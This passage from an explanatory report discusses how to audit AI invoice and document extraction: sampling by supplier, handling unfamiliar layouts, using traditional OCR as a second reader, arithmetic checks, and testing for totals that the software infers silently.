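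Following up each error takes less work. When an auditor finds a wrong total, someone can check five more invoices from the same supplier. If totals go wrong at random 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five will be wrong is only about 5%. If all five are wrong, the company has found a fault that it can correct in every past and future invoice from that supplier. This works only if the audit includes an invoice from that supplier.

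### The reply that new layouts are few

Jin and colleagues' system scores a value partly by its position in similar past documents, and they concede that this signal is weak on a new layout. They consider the weakness mild because banks mostly process the same forms from the same counterparties. They argue that a new layout is rare and that the system will send it to a person. That document then joins the past examples, so the layout becomes familiar after a few occurrences.

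If 2% of the invoices in the running example have unfamiliar layouts, checking all ten fields on those 2,000 invoices costs $4,000 a year, a small fraction of what the company saves by leaving most other fields unchecked.

Newer models may also need less help with layouts than older ones did. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an older machine-learning method whose precision fell from 91.9% on familiar templates to 67.2% on a new one. Two language models, given examples from one family of templates, reached 95.2% and 91.5% on templates with a different structure, so even the better one got about one value in 20 wrong. These results are only roughly comparable with the older method's because the unseen templates were different.

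For a payments department with a stable list of suppliers, this reply is largely right, but it depends on the software recognizing that a document is new. The OCBC system compares pages by the position of their text, not its content. A page will therefore look familiar if a supplier keeps its design but swaps the columns for net and gross amounts, or if a new supplier uses the same accounting software as an old one. A simple rule on the supplier's tax number would catch the second case but not the first.

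Learning from past documents can also go wrong. If a clerk approves the amount before discount as the total on the first few invoices, the system learns to expect the total in that position and gives the next wrong value a higher score. Clerks may well make this mistake, since checkers are worse at spotting a value in the wrong field than a wrong digit. Double entry of the critical values is therefore worthwhile for the first few invoices in a new layout.

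New layouts are also common in some settings. A university that admits students from a hundred countries regularly receives unfamiliar transcripts, and in the land-register project each new village has its own registers. When Munim and colleagues chose the loosest cut-off that gave 99% accuracy on 14 villages, the accepted pages from 15 other villages were 98.7% accurate. A more cautious cut-off, based on a statistical bound, reached 99.2%. But no rule that accepted a useful share of pages reached 99% in every village. They advise starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and an audit of the pages that passed. All their villages were in one district, so a new district could be harder still.

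### What the other defences miss

A second model is most useful when the first one invents text. In the Uruguayan archive, different models wrote different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing them would have exposed the guesses. For legible but odd text, traditional OCR is a good second system because it doesn't tend to correct spelling. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same advantage in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. When they altered characters on the page, all five vision-language models deviated more from the printed text than either traditional system did.

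Traditional OCR is much less useful on handwriting. In the land-register study, the OCR program's output contained the right record number on at most 49% of index pages and 25% of full records. As a second reader, it would have disagreed with correct values so often that people would have had to check most pages. No second reader can help when both readers see the same misleading page, as with an altered scan or a contract whose amendment is in another file.

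Arithmetic checks don't depend on the layout, so they are valuable on invoices from new suppliers. They would probably catch a pre-discount amount recorded as the total, if the software extracted the tax and net amount correctly. They miss errors in fields that aren't part of a sum, and the cheque experiment suggests that a model may fill in a missing amount with one that makes the sum work.

A company can test for silent failure by covering the total on 100 of its old invoices, running them through the software and counting how often it returns a total without a warning. In each of those cases, the software has inferred the total but presented it as if it had read it. The test would be more convincing if it used realistic stains as well as black boxes to cover the totals.

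An audit weighted towards rare document types finds errors that a random audit misses. If the company has 1,000 suppliers, checking the total on one invoice from each costs about $1,000 at $1 a field. Unless the auditors make mistakes, this would find every supplier whose totals the software always gets wrong, including one that sends a single invoice a month. It would usually miss a supplier whose totals are wrong only on two-page invoices. If one in ten of that supplier's invoices has two pages, checking one invoice has a 10% chance of finding the problem. The company also needs a reliable list of suppliers to sample from, and the list may contain errors if the software extracted the suppliers' names.

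The remaining defence is to have people always check certain types of document, whatever the score. Sensible candidates are handwritten pages, documents in languages the company hasn't tested, contracts that refer to another agreement, and scans below a set quality. Simple rules that don't rely on the extraction model should pick these out. For example, a search for the word "amendment" can flag a file even if the model has missed a changed term.

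Such a list covers only the types someone has thought of, so the company has to add to it whenever an audit or complaint reveals another. The people who check these documents also need a way to say they can't tell. If a stain covers the total, a clerk looking at the same scan can only guess, as the model did, and the right step is to ask the supplier for another copy.
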